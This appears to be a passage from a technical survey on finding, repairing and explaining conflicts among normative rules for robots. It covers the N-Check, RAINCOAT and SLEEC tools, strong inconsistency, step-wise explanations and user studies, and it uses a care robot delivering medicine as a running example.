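Feng and colleagues tested N-Check on 233 rules for nine systems. Eight of the paper's authors wrote the rules: an ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher, a psychologist, a safety analyst and three engineers. They worked in small groups, reviewed their rules by hand and then went through the results with the authors who developed N-Check. The analysis took less than a minute per system.

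| System | Rules | "Unless" clauses | Situational conflicts | Redundant rules | Confirmed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI, help at home | 39 | 8 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| ASPEN, forest protection | 15 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| AutoCar, response to emergency vehicles | 19 | 20 | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| BSN, patient monitoring | 29 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| DressAssist, help with dressing | 31 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| CSI-Cobot, factory robot | 20 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
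| DAISY, hospital triage | 26 | 20 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| DPA, data-processing agreements | 26 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| SafeSCAD, driver attention | 28 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 4 |

N-Check also found two cases in which the SafeSCAD rules prevented the system from doing its job. These bring the number of confirmed issues to 68, although the paper's abstract gives 62 and its table of repairs 63. Each of the 20 conflicts involved two or three rules. The dressing robot had by far the most exceptions but only one conflict, while SafeSCAD had the fewest exceptions and the most conflicts. Perhaps the people who wrote the dressing rules had already noticed conflicts and written exceptions for them.

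The groups added a rule in 60 per cent of their changes, refined an existing rule in 23 per cent, deleted one in 10 per cent and merged rules in 7 per cent. Many of the additions must have closed gaps, which were the most common kind of issue. The SafeSCAD group, which had eight of the 20 conflicts, made nine of the 20 refinements.

The study shows that the method finds real problems in rules that people have already reviewed. It doesn't show how many conflicts the method missed, or whether somebody who hadn't written the rules could use the diagnosis to repair them. The participants were co-authors judging their own rules with the developers available, and there was no comparison group. They estimated that using N-Check instead of the manual review would have saved them at least ten hours, but nobody measured this.

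Repairs can also introduce new conflicts. The Normative Requirements Repository's *CSI Cobot (Confident Safety Integration for Collaborative Robots)* page lists the factory robot's rules and the group's corrections. Two of the original rules require the robot to inform the human when it is working, and to move when it informs the human and the route is clear. To close a gap, the group added two rules. The robot must ask permission when a human does something unpredictable, and it must not move when it asks permission.

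In N-Check, a response without a deadline is due at once. If a human does something unpredictable while the robot is working on a clear route, these four rules both require and forbid it to move. The original rules had no situational conflict, so the group would have to rerun the check after the repair.

*LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer version of the tool behind N-Check, with a shorter diagnosis for situational conflicts. The old diagnosis listed the value of every measure, while the new one lists values only for measures that occur in the conflicting rules. In one case this reduced the list from 15 values to three. A philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor each resolved one conflict with each version, and all four were faster with the new version.

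This is weak evidence, because each person worked on a different conflict with each version, and the new version also completed their typing. The doctor, using the old version, resolved the conflict in the help-at-home rules faster than the two people who used the new version.

### A checker that compares rules in pairs

Yaman and colleagues check SLEEC rules with process algebra, a notation for programs that run side by side. Each rule becomes a process that allows some events and blocks others as time passes. To compare two rules, a model checker runs both processes together and looks for a state where no event can happen, though time may still pass.

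One of the drone's rules requires it to go home within a minute if its battery is critical and the air is below 25 degrees. Another forbids it to go home within five minutes of sounding its alarm. The model checker returns a counterexample in which the battery becomes critical when the air is at 20 degrees, the alarm sounds 13 seconds later, and after another 47 seconds the drone must go home but is forbidden to. Such counterexamples can be hard to read. SLEEC-LLM, covered in the section on user studies, uses a language model to explain them.

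The two methods can disagree about the same rules. Suppose that, in the same situation, one rule requires the drone to go home and another requires it to sound its alarm, and that both rules mention both actions. In the process algebra, these rules conflict because each blocks the other's action until its own has occurred. In N-Check's logic, the drone can do both at once. If only one checker gives a warning, the cause may therefore be a difference in how the two methods interpret the rules rather than an error in either program.

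Comparing rules in pairs can also hide part of a conflict. The care robot's problem with the routes looks like this in SLEEC form:

- when MedicineDue then EnterBedroom within 1 minute otherwise EnterCorridor within 1 minute
- when MedicineDue then not EnterBedroom within 5 minutes
- when MedicineDue then not EnterCorridor within 5 minutes

The pairwise check would report a conflict between the first and third rules, because a robot that waits past the first minute can only use the forbidden corridor. A robot that acts within the first minute could still obey both by using the bedroom, and only the second rule prevents that. N-Check tests all the rules together and finds that no run that obeys them can include the trigger.

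Process algebra can also be used to check whether a design for the robot's control software follows the rules. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) presents a single method for writing the rules, checking them and comparing a design with them. The paper is a tutorial that uses a dressing robot as its example.

### When the exception is a separate norm

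SLEEC keeps each exception inside the rule it limits. In practice, the exception may be in another document. A home's privacy policy may say that robots never enter occupied bedrooms, while its emergency plan allows them to enter in an emergency.

In an emergency where the only way to R is through an occupied bedroom, "deliver the medicine" and "never enter an occupied bedroom" conflict. Adding "entry is allowed in an emergency" removes the conflict, so the robot can obey the larger set of norms but not the smaller one. Conflict is then no longer monotonic, but the algorithms for finding conflicts require it to be.

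In one example of what can go wrong, the care robot has norms n1, n2, n3, n5 and x, where x allows entry in an emergency. Norm n4 is left out because it plays no part. There is an emergency, and the corridor is wet as before. The robot still can't meet n1 and n5 together, but it can meet n1, n2, n3 and x together by going through the bedroom.

Suppose the deletion algorithm tries removing x first. The other four norms still conflict, so it drops x for good. It then drops n5, because n1, n2 and n3 conflict without x, and returns {n1, n2, n3}. The nurse would hear about a conflict over the routes, which the emergency plan has already resolved.

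The repairs are wrong as well. The minimal conflicts haven't changed, so their hitting sets still give the repairs {n1}, {n2, n5} and {n3, n5}. But giving up n5 alone is enough, since the robot can then use the bedroom. Anyone who used the old method and gave up n5 would also give up n2 or n3 unnecessarily.

### Strong inconsistency

Brewka, Thimm and Ulbricht repair the theory in *Strong Inconsistency* (2019). Let K be the robot's full set of norms. A subset H of K is strongly inconsistent if the norms in H conflict and still conflict no matter which other norms from K are added.

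In the example, {n1, n2, n3} isn't strongly inconsistent, because adding x makes it consistent. The set {n1, n5} is strongly inconsistent, because it stays inconsistent whichever of n2, n3 and x are added. It is also the only minimal strongly inconsistent set.

Strong inconsistency is monotonic within K. If H stays inconsistent whatever is added to it from K, so does any larger subset of K that contains H. The deletion algorithm, QuickXplain and MARCO therefore work again if their yes/no test is for strong inconsistency.

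Strong inconsistency also restores the duality between conflicts and repairs. A set of norms is not strongly inconsistent exactly when some achievable subset of K contains it. The largest sets that are not strongly inconsistent are therefore the largest achievable sets, and the norms left out of each one form a minimal hitting set of the minimal strongly inconsistent sets. In this example, the minimal hitting sets are {n1} and {n5}, which are the correct repairs.

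When norms have exceptions, a set that hits every conflict is no longer certain to be a working repair, because removing more norms than necessary can bring back a conflict that an exception had resolved. For example, {n5, x} hits the conflict {n1, n5}, but removing both n5 and x leaves n1, n2 and n3, which conflict.

The test also takes more computation. To confirm that {n1, n5} is strongly inconsistent, a program may have to try it with all eight selections of the other three norms. If there are thirty norms, a pair has more than 268 million selections of the other 28.

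If every exception only permits something, as is often the case, adding an exception never creates a conflict. The program can then keep all the exceptions in the background, along with the map and the facts, and search only the other norms. With x in the background, n1, n2 and n3 are achievable, and the deletion algorithm returns {n1, n5} whatever order it tests the norms in. This method fails when exceptions have exceptions, for example if the home adds that the emergency rule doesn't apply to residents in quarantine.

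SLEEC avoids the problem differently, by writing the exceptions into the rules. If n2 reads "never enter an occupied bedroom unless there is an emergency", adding or removing the rule also adds or removes its exception. Any run that satisfies a set of such rules therefore also satisfies every subset of it. But whoever adds an exception has to find and rewrite every rule it affects.

### Terms that seem unrelated to a program

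A conflict can also depend on what the words mean. *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (Feng, Marsso et al., 2024) gives two rules for a device with a low battery. One requires it to mute notifications, and the other requires it to send the user a warning. A person sees the conflict at once, but N-Check treats MuteNotifications and SendUserWarning as unrelated events that can happen together.

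Their method, RAINCOAT, uses a language model to propose the missing relations before the check, such as that two events exclude each other or that one always comes before the other. The model has to give a reason before its verdict, which in their experience made its answers more consistent. Asking for a confidence score didn't help, because the scores seemed arbitrary.

A program then looks for contradictions among the proposed relations. If the model's output lists one event as a special case of another and also lists the two as mutually exclusive, at least one of those relations must be removed. Finally, people who know the system accept or reject the remaining relations.

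For the nine systems in the N-Check study, GPT-4 proposed 103 relations that passed the search for contradictions. An ethicist, a lawyer, a philosopher and a psychologist accepted 53 of them by majority, including only 6 of the 25 for AutoCar. A relation can be false without contradicting anything, so people still need to review those that pass the search. A newer model may do better, but even one false claim that two events exclude each other can produce a spurious conflict.

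The accepted relations revealed 13 new issues, of which six were rules in vacuous conflict and seven were redundant rules. N-Check had previously found no vacuous conflicts in these systems, and Feng and colleagues had attributed this to the careful manual review. Both the review and N-Check's earlier analysis had missed at least six.

In a second experiment, a lawyer and a doctor wrote 57 rules for Casper, a robot that supports people with dementia, without any automated checks. A later check found 24 conflicts and 12 redundant rules. A philosopher and a psychologist used the whole RAINCOAT method for the same robot and finished with 26 rules and no conflicts. The absence of conflicts is expected, because the method continues until no known conflict remains. Each group had only two people, so the difference in the number of rules may partly reflect who wrote them.

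### A correct core for the wrong rule

In RAINCOAT, people write the rules, but a language model can also write them. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2024) use one to translate a traveller's request into constraints. If no trip satisfies them, a solver returns a core, which the model uses to suggest a change, such as a larger budget.

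This division of labour makes sense because language models are good with words and solvers are reliable at proving that something is impossible. However, the solver's guarantee covers only the formulas it receives. Suppose the bedroom is empty all day, the corridor is wet, and the nurse has cancelled the appointment at the dock. The robot could meet every remaining norm by going through the bedroom. But the model translates n2, "never enter an occupied bedroom", as G ¬inBedroom, which bans the robot from the bedroom even when it is empty.

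The solver correctly finds that the formulas for n1, n2 and n3 form a minimal conflict. The robot then wrongly tells the nurse that it can't deliver on time without entering an occupied bedroom or crossing a wet floor. If she gives up n3, the robot crosses the wet floor unnecessarily.

The model might instead produce a repair that lifts n2 for the night. The robot would then deliver through the empty bedroom, and the repair would seem to work. But the home would also have allowed the robot to disturb a resident who came back early.

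The checks for restrictive rules and gaps can help here because they compare formulas with concrete behaviour. If somebody states that the robot should be able to pass through an empty bedroom, the check shows that the formula for n2 forbids it. It is safer for that person to work from the original English sentence, because the model that mistranslated the norm may make the same mistake with the example.

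A translation that is too weak is harder to notice. Suppose the bedroom is occupied again, the appointment stands, and the model translates n1 as F atR, leaving out the deadline. The robot can then satisfy all five formulas by waiting at the dock until step 3 and taking the long way round. The planner succeeds, so there is no core and no explanation, and the nurse learns of the mistake when the medicine arrives at step 7.

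## How much of a conflict to show: which rules, which facts, which steps

Even when every formula matches the rule that people meant, a designer must still decide how much of the result the robot should tell the nurse. The robot could report one conflict or all of them. It could name only the norms, or also include facts such as the wet floor and the occupied bedroom. It could also show, step by step, why these norms and facts conflict.

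### One conflict, a preferred one or all of them

A repair or a least bad plan has to deal with every conflict at once, but a list of clashing rules can cover just one, so the robot can report {n1, n5}, {n1, n2, n3} or both.

The usual argument for {n1, n5} is that it is the smallest conflict. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026), a paper on explaining the results of optimisation programs, recommends the smallest conflict because shorter explanations are easier to understand. Finding one takes a lot of computation in general, but according to the paper, the solver CPLEX finds one for most problems in practice, using shortcuts that don't guarantee the smallest.

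An explanation's length is only a rough guide to its difficulty. Foschini, Defresne and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles*, give two explanations of why a cell in a Sudoku must contain a 6. One uses four filled cells and three rules. The other uses eight filled cells and one rule, and is easier to follow because the eight cells share a row, column or block and 6 is the only number left. Each explanation corresponds to a minimal conflict, since its cells and rules contradict the assumption that the cell is not a 6.

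Foschini and colleagues therefore learn which explanations a person prefers. They give an explanation y the cost

f(y) = w₁φ₁(y) + … + wₚφₚ(y)

Each φᵢ(y) counts something in explanation y, such as filled cells or rules, and wᵢ is the weight of that count. An explanation's score is the sum of its weighted counts, and lower is better. The program shows two explanations, the person picks one, and the program adds η(φ(rejected) − φ(chosen)) to the weights, where η sets the size of the change. Suppose the short explanation has 4 filled cells and 3 rules, the long one has 8 filled cells and 1 rule, and both weights start at 1. The short explanation then scores 7 and the long one 9. If the person picks the long one and η is 0.2, the weight for cells falls to 0.2 and the weight for rules rises to 1.4, leaving aside a rescaling step. The short explanation now scores 5 and the long one 3.

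Thirty people tried this on Sudokus. After 10 choices, they picked the smallest explanation 52 per cent of the time and the learned one 25 per cent. After 30 choices, they picked the learned one 71 per cent of the time and the smallest 11 per cent. They were choosing what they liked, which may differ from what they understood best. Each person also spent 45 to 90 minutes on about 400 comparisons, which a nurse won't do during a shift. She could rank her norms for QuickXplain in a minute, but a ranking can't express that one long explanation is easier than a short one.

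Some conflicts are easier to understand than others, as *Exploiting Symmetries in MUS Computation* (2024) points out, so a program may have to compute several even if the nurse sees only one. Showing conflicts one at a time can also lead the nurse to give up more than necessary. The nurse might give up n5 to resolve the first conflict and then n1 to resolve the second, although giving up n1 alone would have resolved both.

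The care robot's two conflicts share a member, so she might have resolved both if she happened to withdraw it. But in an example from *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (2026), one conflict consists of statement 4 alone and the other of statements 1, 2 and 3, so withdrawing a statement from one cannot resolve the other.

The robot has little reason to hide either conflict when there are only two. A full list of the 252 conflicts among ten patient visits would be useless, but those conflicts differ only in which patients they name. *Exploiting Symmetries in MUS Computation* uses interchangeable constraints of this kind to speed up the search for conflicts. The robot could use the same information to shorten its report by naming five visits that clash and adding that any other set of five would clash too.

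### Why n1 is not to blame for being in both conflicts

A nurse who sees both conflicts will notice that n1 is the only norm in both. *Recursive Online Enumeration of All Minimal Unsatisfiable Subsets* (2017) calls such a member "critical", which means that the robot could meet all the other norms if n1 were removed, not that n1 is a bad rule.

The norm n1 is in every conflict only because no other norm requires the robot to leave the dock, so it would still be in every conflict however badly the other norms were written. Suppose someone adds a norm n6, meaning to type "never leave the dock unlocked", but accidentally omits the last word. This creates a third conflict, {n1, n6}. The critical norm is still n1, even though the mistake is in n6, which is in only one of the three conflicts.

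Whether a norm is critical also depends on how people write the list. Suppose the pharmacy's rules repeat n1 word for word. The robot's duties stay the same, but there are now four conflicts, two with each copy, and no norm is in all of them.

In the lift example, the ban on going up without a request was critical and also sensible to change, but an engineer knows the change is sensible because they know what lifts are for. In the care home, the critical norm is the one that gets a patient their medicine.

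### Rules alone, or rules and facts

So far, the map and the facts of the day have stayed in the background. Suppose the designer moves three of them out, so that the algorithms can include them in a conflict or leave them out:

- f1: the bedroom is occupied.
- f2: the corridor floor is wet.
- f3: the long way takes four moves.

The conflict over the routes now has six members, {n1, n2, n3, f1, f2, f3}. It is minimal because removing any member makes a plan possible.

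| Member removed | Plan that becomes possible |
|---|---|
| n1 | wait at the dock |
| n2 | go through the occupied bedroom |
| n3 | cross the wet floor |
| f1 | go through the bedroom, if it is empty |
| f2 | take the corridor, if it is dry |
| f3 | go the long way round, if it takes two or three moves |

The longer list shows that the norms clash because of the current facts, and might not clash if those facts change. It also lets the nurse check the facts. If a faulty sensor reported the wet floor, she can see the error from the doorway, whereas with a list of norms alone she could only choose one to give up. The duality between conflicts and repairs still holds, so the same computation gives changes to the world as well as to the rules. There are now six minimal repairs: dropping n1, or dropping n5 together with any one of n2, n3, f1, f2 and f3.

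Keeping facts in the background can even hide a conflict. Suppose the bedroom is locked as well as occupied. With the facts fixed, the conflict over the routes shrinks to {n1, n3}, because the robot can't enter the bedroom whether or not n2 forbids it. A nurse who fetches the key will then find that n2 still forbids that route. If facts can be members of a conflict, she sees two conflicts before she fetches the key, one containing the fact that the bedroom is locked and the other containing n2 and f1.

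Adding facts makes the conflict longer, and it is hard to know where to stop. The clash also depends on the robot starting at D, its making one move per step, there being no fourth route, the resident staying in the bedroom and the floor not drying by itself. Including all of these would give the conflict eleven members, most of which would only annoy the nurse. *Trustworthy and Explainable Decision-Making for Workforce allocation* (2024) reports that conflicts in tests of a staff-scheduling tool had ten members on average, whether the schedule covered 6 hours or 24. Users of that tool decide which constraints are fixed.

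To find a repair, it makes sense to hold fixed the facts that nobody can change, such as the length of the long way. To explain the failure, it makes sense to hold fixed the facts that the listener already knows, which may be different ones. A nurse who thinks the long way takes three moves needs to be told f3, although she can't change it. Another nurse who has just walked past the wet floor doesn't need to be told f2, although it is the easiest fact to change.

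The designer also has to decide what removing a fact allows. In the table, removing f3 allows any length of two or more moves. If it also allowed a length of one move, the robot could reach R at step 1 and be back at the dock in time, so f3 would also be part of the conflict over the dock.

A conflict can also include a limit on cost. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* uses such a limit to answer questions about alternatives. With the weights from the section on changes, the robot used the corridor at a cost of 3. If the nurse asks why it didn't use the bedroom, the program requires a plan that goes through the bedroom and costs at most 3, and looks for a conflict. The best bedroom plan costs 4, so the conflict includes the cost limit, and the robot can reply that the bedroom was possible but worse. A conflict without the limit would mean that the hard constraints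 alone rule out the alternative.

### A list or a derivation

Six members are easy to read, but the nurse still has to work out how they combine and trust the planner's result that no plan satisfies them all. A derivation solves both problems by splitting the conflict into inferences small enough to check.

A record of the solver's own work would not be a useful explanation. Solvers mostly search, and the 2020 survey *Machine Reasoning Explainability* repeats an older complaint that a trace of a search amounts to "I tried this and then that and hit a dead end". Many solvers can also produce a formal proof, but its steps often derive long, complicated constraints that are useful only to another program.

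Bart Bogaerts, Emilio Gamba and Tias Guns proposed step-wise explanations in *A framework for step-wise explaining how to solve constraint satisfaction problems* (2020). Each step is a triple (E, S, N). E contains facts that were given or that earlier steps derived, S contains some of the user's constraints, and N contains the new facts that follow from E and S together. If anything is removed from E or S, N no longer follows. They developed the method for logic puzzles with one solution, but it later proved useful for problems with no solution, where the last step derives a contradiction.

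For the conflict over the routes, let "route" mean the way by which the robot first reaches R.

| Step | Facts used (E) | Norm used (S) | Conclusion (N) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | f3 | n1 | the route is not the long way |
| 2 | f1 | n2 | the route is not the bedroom |
| 3 | conclusions of steps 1 and 2 | n1 | the route is the corridor |
| 4 | f2, conclusion of step 3 | n3 | contradiction |

Each step contains its own small minimal conflict. Step 2 concludes that the robot does not go through the bedroom. The opposite assumption, that it does, conflicts with f1 and n2 together but with neither alone. To find the step, a program holds the opposite of the conclusion fixed and searches the facts and constraints for a minimal set that conflicts with it.

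The first section's argument that the robot can't reach R and get back to the dock before step 4 is already a short derivation of the other conflict.

### Finding short derivations

The same conclusion usually has many derivations, so a program needs a measure of how easy a step is. Bogaerts, Gamba and Guns use a cost function, for example one that adds a penalty for every fact and constraint in a step. In *Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization* (2023), a program repeatedly looks for the easiest next step by this measure and adds its conclusions to the known facts until nothing is left to explain.

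Every value derived while solving a puzzle is part of the solution, but when a problem is impossible, many easy steps don't help show why. From n4, for example, a program can derive that the robot makes no sound at step 1, which is true but doesn't help explain the conflict here. Bleukx, Devriendt and colleagues (2023), in *Simplifying Step-Wise Explanation Sequences*, therefore build a sequence quickly and then prune it. Their program tries single constraints first, then pairs and so on, and derives everything it can. It then goes through the steps from last to first and deletes each one that the later steps don't need. Finally, it reduces the input of each remaining step to a minimal set.

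One example has four numbers p, q, r and s, each from 0 to 3. The constraints are p + q ≤ 1, q + 2r ≤ 4, 3s + p + r ≤ 1, and that all four numbers differ. The first pass takes four steps to reach a contradiction, but two are enough. The third constraint forces p, r and s to be 0 or 1, and three numbers with only two possible values can't all differ.

Bleukx and colleagues tested whether the best derivation starts from a minimal conflict, which removes everything irrelevant in advance. They used 50 Sudokus with a wrong entry, 50 factory schedules with an impossible deadline and 202 models with a deliberate error. The table gives averages after pruning.

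| Problems | Steps, starting from all constraints | Steps, starting from a minimal conflict | Most constraints in one step, all constraints | Most constraints in one step, minimal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudokus | 26.3 | 27.9 | 1.00 | 2.04 |
| Factory schedules | 35.7 | 38.1 | 1.02 | 1.35 |
| Models with an error | 5.9 | 5.5 | 1.32 | 1.48 |

Starting from a minimal conflict made the hardest step harder in all three groups. The rules of Sudoku overlap, so some follow from others, and a minimal conflict leaves those out. A step that could have used one of the missing rules then has to combine two of the others. Keeping a redundant rule can therefore help someone follow the reasoning, but someone looking for a repair might withdraw that rule and still have the conflict. A derivation from a minimal conflict avoids this problem, because withdrawing any of its members ends that conflict.

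The 2023 method was also slow, and it ran out of time or memory on 29 of 102 faulty models. In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) start from the solver's formal proof instead of searching for each step. They remove steps about helper variables that the user never wrote, replace the solver's internal constraints with the user's own, drop intermediate conclusions that involve several variables, and can then shrink the reasons for each step. On Sudokus and factory schedules, their quickest version was about a hundred times faster than the 2023 method, and their slowest was at least ten times faster.

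They describe the results as similar in quality to before. That seems generous for Sudokus, where their best version averaged 63 steps, compared with 37 before, and its hardest step used 3.4 constraints on average, compared with 1.2. In more than half the Sudokus, no step needed more than one constraint, so a few bad cases account for much of the difference in constraints.

Some problems can't be solved without trying alternatives, and a derivation for them has to include the failed attempts. One way to include them is to give a difficult step its own nested derivation, which assumes the opposite of the step's conclusion and reaches a contradiction. Bleukx, Stuckey and Guns (2026), in *Towards Step-Wise Explanations of Large Search Trees*, build nested explanations from solver proofs and find that they can often be concise even when the solver had to search widely. The nesting sometimes becomes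 deep, which they leave as an open problem. All these results measure explanations by counting steps and constraints, but a nurse may still not read through a derivation of 26 easy steps.

### Naming the first subgoal the robot can't reach

Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues, in *Why Can’t You Do That HAL?*, shorten the argument to a few facts and one failed milestone. They assume that a person who is surprised by a failure had some plan in mind, either because they didn't know a relevant fact or because they didn't see its consequences. The designer lists the facts that the person may not know, and the program works in three stages:

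1. It simplifies the planning task by leaving out facts from that list, then finds the cheapest set of facts that makes the task unsolvable again when it puts them back. The cost of a fact stands for the effort of explaining it.
2. An unsolvable task has no plans from which to learn what a plan would need. The program therefore takes a slightly simpler version that is still solvable and finds its landmarks, which are conditions that every plan for it must make true at some point.
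3. It tests these landmarks in order in the unsolvable version and names the first one that the robot can't reach.

In one example, a rover has to collect a rock sample at a place called P4, but the ground on the way there is too rough. The mission controller, who has a less detailed map, asks why the rover doesn't fetch the sample. The answer is that the rover can't cross some stretches of ground and therefore can't get to P4.

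In the care robot example, suppose the nurse has cancelled the dock appointment and n1, n2 and n3 are compulsory. She knows the map but may or may not know each of f1 and f2, so there are four versions of the task.

| Facts in the task | Solvable? | Landmark on the way to R |
|---|---|---|
| neither | yes | the bedroom or the corridor |
| f1, bedroom occupied | yes | the corridor |
| f2, floor wet | yes | the bedroom |
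| f1 and f2 | no | |

The program has to tell her both facts, because either one alone leaves the task solvable. If it takes its landmarks from the version with only the wet floor, the robot says, "The floor is wet and the bedroom is occupied. To deliver on time I would have to go through the bedroom, and I can't." If it takes them from the version with only the occupied bedroom, the robot names the corridor instead. Both explanations are true, but they draw attention to different remedies.

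The first stage is again a search for a conflict, but now the norms are fixed and the facts are the candidates. Putting facts back can only remove plans, so the search is monotonic, and {f1, f2} is a minimal conflict among the facts. Göbelbecker and colleagues also keep the goals fixed and look at facts, but their excuses are changes that would help, while this answer is a milestone that fails. The nurse can't learn from either one which norm keeps the robot out of the bedroom, so she might think the door was locked.

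Sreedharan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks from each of eight kinds, and it finished them all within the 100-minute limit. The average time ranged from 8 seconds to 34 minutes. They measured the size of an explanation by counting the places where its facts appear in the task description. For block stacking, the size was 11.6, compared with 30.2 for explaining the whole task. For one kind of task with limited resources, it was 843 compared with 881, so the person would have to learn nearly everything. The section on user studies describes what people thought of the explanations.

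The method is useful when something blocks the only way forward, but less so when the robot can reach each landmark separately but not all of them together. If the robot has time for only four of ten patient visits, in any order, it can still make any single visit, so no landmark fails. The program then names only the final goal, which the nurse already knew was out of reach. A minimal conflict of five visits would at least show her that the visits compete for time.

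## What studies with users show

A program can count the norms, facts and steps in an explanation, but researchers have to test explanations with people to learn whether a user such as a nurse will understand them. So far, most participants have been students or people paid to take part online, who read formulas, planned errands, repaired rules or rated written dialogues.

### Reading and writing temporal formulas

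The simplest way to report a conflict is to print the formulas that clash, but this helps only readers who understand them. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) took up this problem in *Little Tricky Logic* after two of them heard a roboticist make a mistake while introducing LTL in a talk. Neither the speaker nor the audience noticed the mistake.

They began with 90 students in a university logic course, who wrote questions for one another. They then gave the most revealing questions to 57 students in 2021, to 29 researchers who already knew LTL, and to 11 students in 2022 who explained their reasoning aloud. The table gives the share of wrong translations.

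| Task | Students, 2021 | Researchers | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a formula to English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| From English to a formula | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them for all three groups. Mistakes in writing formulas also do the most harm, as with the mistranslated n2 in the section on norms written by people.

The most common mistake in writing norms was to leave out G. Suppose a designer writes n2 as ¬(inBedroom ∧ occupied). Without G, the formula applies only to step 0, when the robot is still at the dock. The robot could then satisfy n1, n2 and n3 by going through the bedroom while a resident is in it, so the conflict over the routes would not appear in the list.

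Participants had the most trouble reading "until". Many wrongly thought that φ U ψ can be true even if ψ never happens, including half of the students in 2021 and nine of the 11 in 2022. Someone who reads ¬sound U atR this way will think that a robot can comply by staying silent at the dock forever, and won't see why the norm conflicts with anything that keeps the robot there.

Specialists can make mistakes too. Some participants put an extra G into an "until" formula and wrote (G red) U ¬red. Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but by the usual definition of "until", it is true whenever the red light is off at step 0.

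In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave people a task closer to approving a robot's rules. The study used signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for quantities that change over time. Its 62 participants, some of whom knew formal methods, had to decide whether a set of constraints would keep an agent safe and let it finish its task in a game of capture the flag. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points.

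Familiarity with formal methods and level of education both affected accuracy. Participants also tended to approve what they saw, so they were more accurate on valid specifications than on invalid ones. This bias is a problem when someone has to check a translated norm, because the check is meant to catch faulty translations.

A robot should therefore show the nurse the rule's original wording instead of its formula, although an engineer still has to check the translation.

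### Choosing goals with and without explanations

Conflicts among goals are easier to test on lay people because nobody has to read a formula. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler, Brandao and colleagues, 2022) reports an online study of three planning tasks, with 100 participants per task. About half took part in all three, so the total was 195 people.

Each goal was worth a fixed number of points. For up to 30 minutes, participants selected goals, had a planner look for a plan that reached all of them, and then revised their selection. They were paid £5 plus a bonus of up to £2.50, which rose with their point total. Half of the participants on each task could also ask why a plan missed a goal, or why there was no plan, and received answers based on minimal unsolvable goal subsets (MUGS). Neither the planner nor the answers took the points into account.

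Participants with the explanations had a higher average total on all three tasks. The table gives the p-values for the differences in averages. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Task | Goals | Conflicts | After 9 min | After 18 min | After 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
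| A parent's afternoon | 13 | 25 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Delivering packages | 15 | 37 | 0.46 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Mars rover | 14 | 102 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.88 |

The advantage was significant throughout for the parent's afternoon and from 15 minutes onwards for the packages. On the rover task, participants with explanations progressed faster at first, but the others almost caught up. Experience with the tool seems to have mattered there, since among people with explanations, those who had already used it on another task did better than newcomers. When Eifler and colleagues compared only the experienced participants, the advantage of having explanations was larger but still not significant.

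People with explanations also tended to be more satisfied with their result. Of the four comparisons of satisfaction, one had a p-value of 0.02 and the others ranged from 0.07 to 0.31. A later paper by some of the same researchers describes none of these differences as significant, which seems fair because one such value among four comparisons is weak evidence. On average, participants rated the helpfulness of the explanations 6 out of 7.

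How Eifler and colleagues selected participants may have exaggerated the benefit. They removed people who had access to the explanations but never asked a question. Those people may also have been less interested in the task, and the researchers could not identify and remove similar people from the other group.

The researchers take the higher totals as a sign that participants understood the task better, but a person can score well without understanding much. Sometimes the answer to a question is that the plan can include the missing goal without dropping any of the others. Anyone who asks about each goal and ticks it whenever this answer appears will gain points, even if they don't know why the other goals clash.

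The free-text answers suggest what else people wanted to know. Of the suggestions from participants who received no explanations, 16 per cent were for something like the answers about conflicts that the other participants got. Another 14 per cent were questions about the task, such as whether one truck could leave a package for another to pick up, which a list of clashing goals doesn't answer.

### A chart, fewer plans and a conversation

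In *Iterative Planning with MUGS Explanations* (2026), Schmalz, Groß and colleagues tested two changes meant to improve how people receive explanations, which had already shown some benefit. They gave 30 people the earlier tool, 30 a version with a chart of the conflicts, and 30 a version that no longer computed an example plan for each choice of goals. All 90 watched a video, passed a comprehension check, practised, and then spent up to 20 minutes on each of the three tasks.

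The chart has a row for each goal and a column of dots for each conflict. Bars show how many conflicts each goal belongs to, and a grid shows which pairs of goals often occur in the same conflict. People with the chart scored about the same as people with the plain list. They rated the answer to "Why is this goal not satisfied?" as more helpful (p = 0.019 and 0.023 on two tests), but there was no such difference for the answer to why a whole selection was impossible, which usually contained more conflicts.

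The goals with the most conflicts are at the top of the chart, and Schmalz and colleagues suggest that users may want to consider giving those up first. In the care home, the first would be n1, delivering the medicine.

The plans were removed because computing one took 25 seconds on average and up to five minutes, whereas the list of conflicts is enough to determine within seconds whether a choice of goals is achievable. The study's only significant difference in scores was between the earlier tool and the version without plans, and it favoured the earlier tool. The paper is inconsistent about which task showed this difference. The passage with the p-values (0.022 and 0.025 after 12 minutes) places it in the parent's afternoon, while two other passages place it in the package task.

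Schmalz and colleagues conclude that example plans offer no advantage when people are shown the conflicts. That conclusion is too strong, because a study with groups of 30 can easily miss a moderate effect, and the one clear difference goes against it. Even in the versions with plans, participants saw only the list of goals the plan reached, not the plan itself. The study therefore doesn't settle whether the nurse would benefit from seeing the robot's route.

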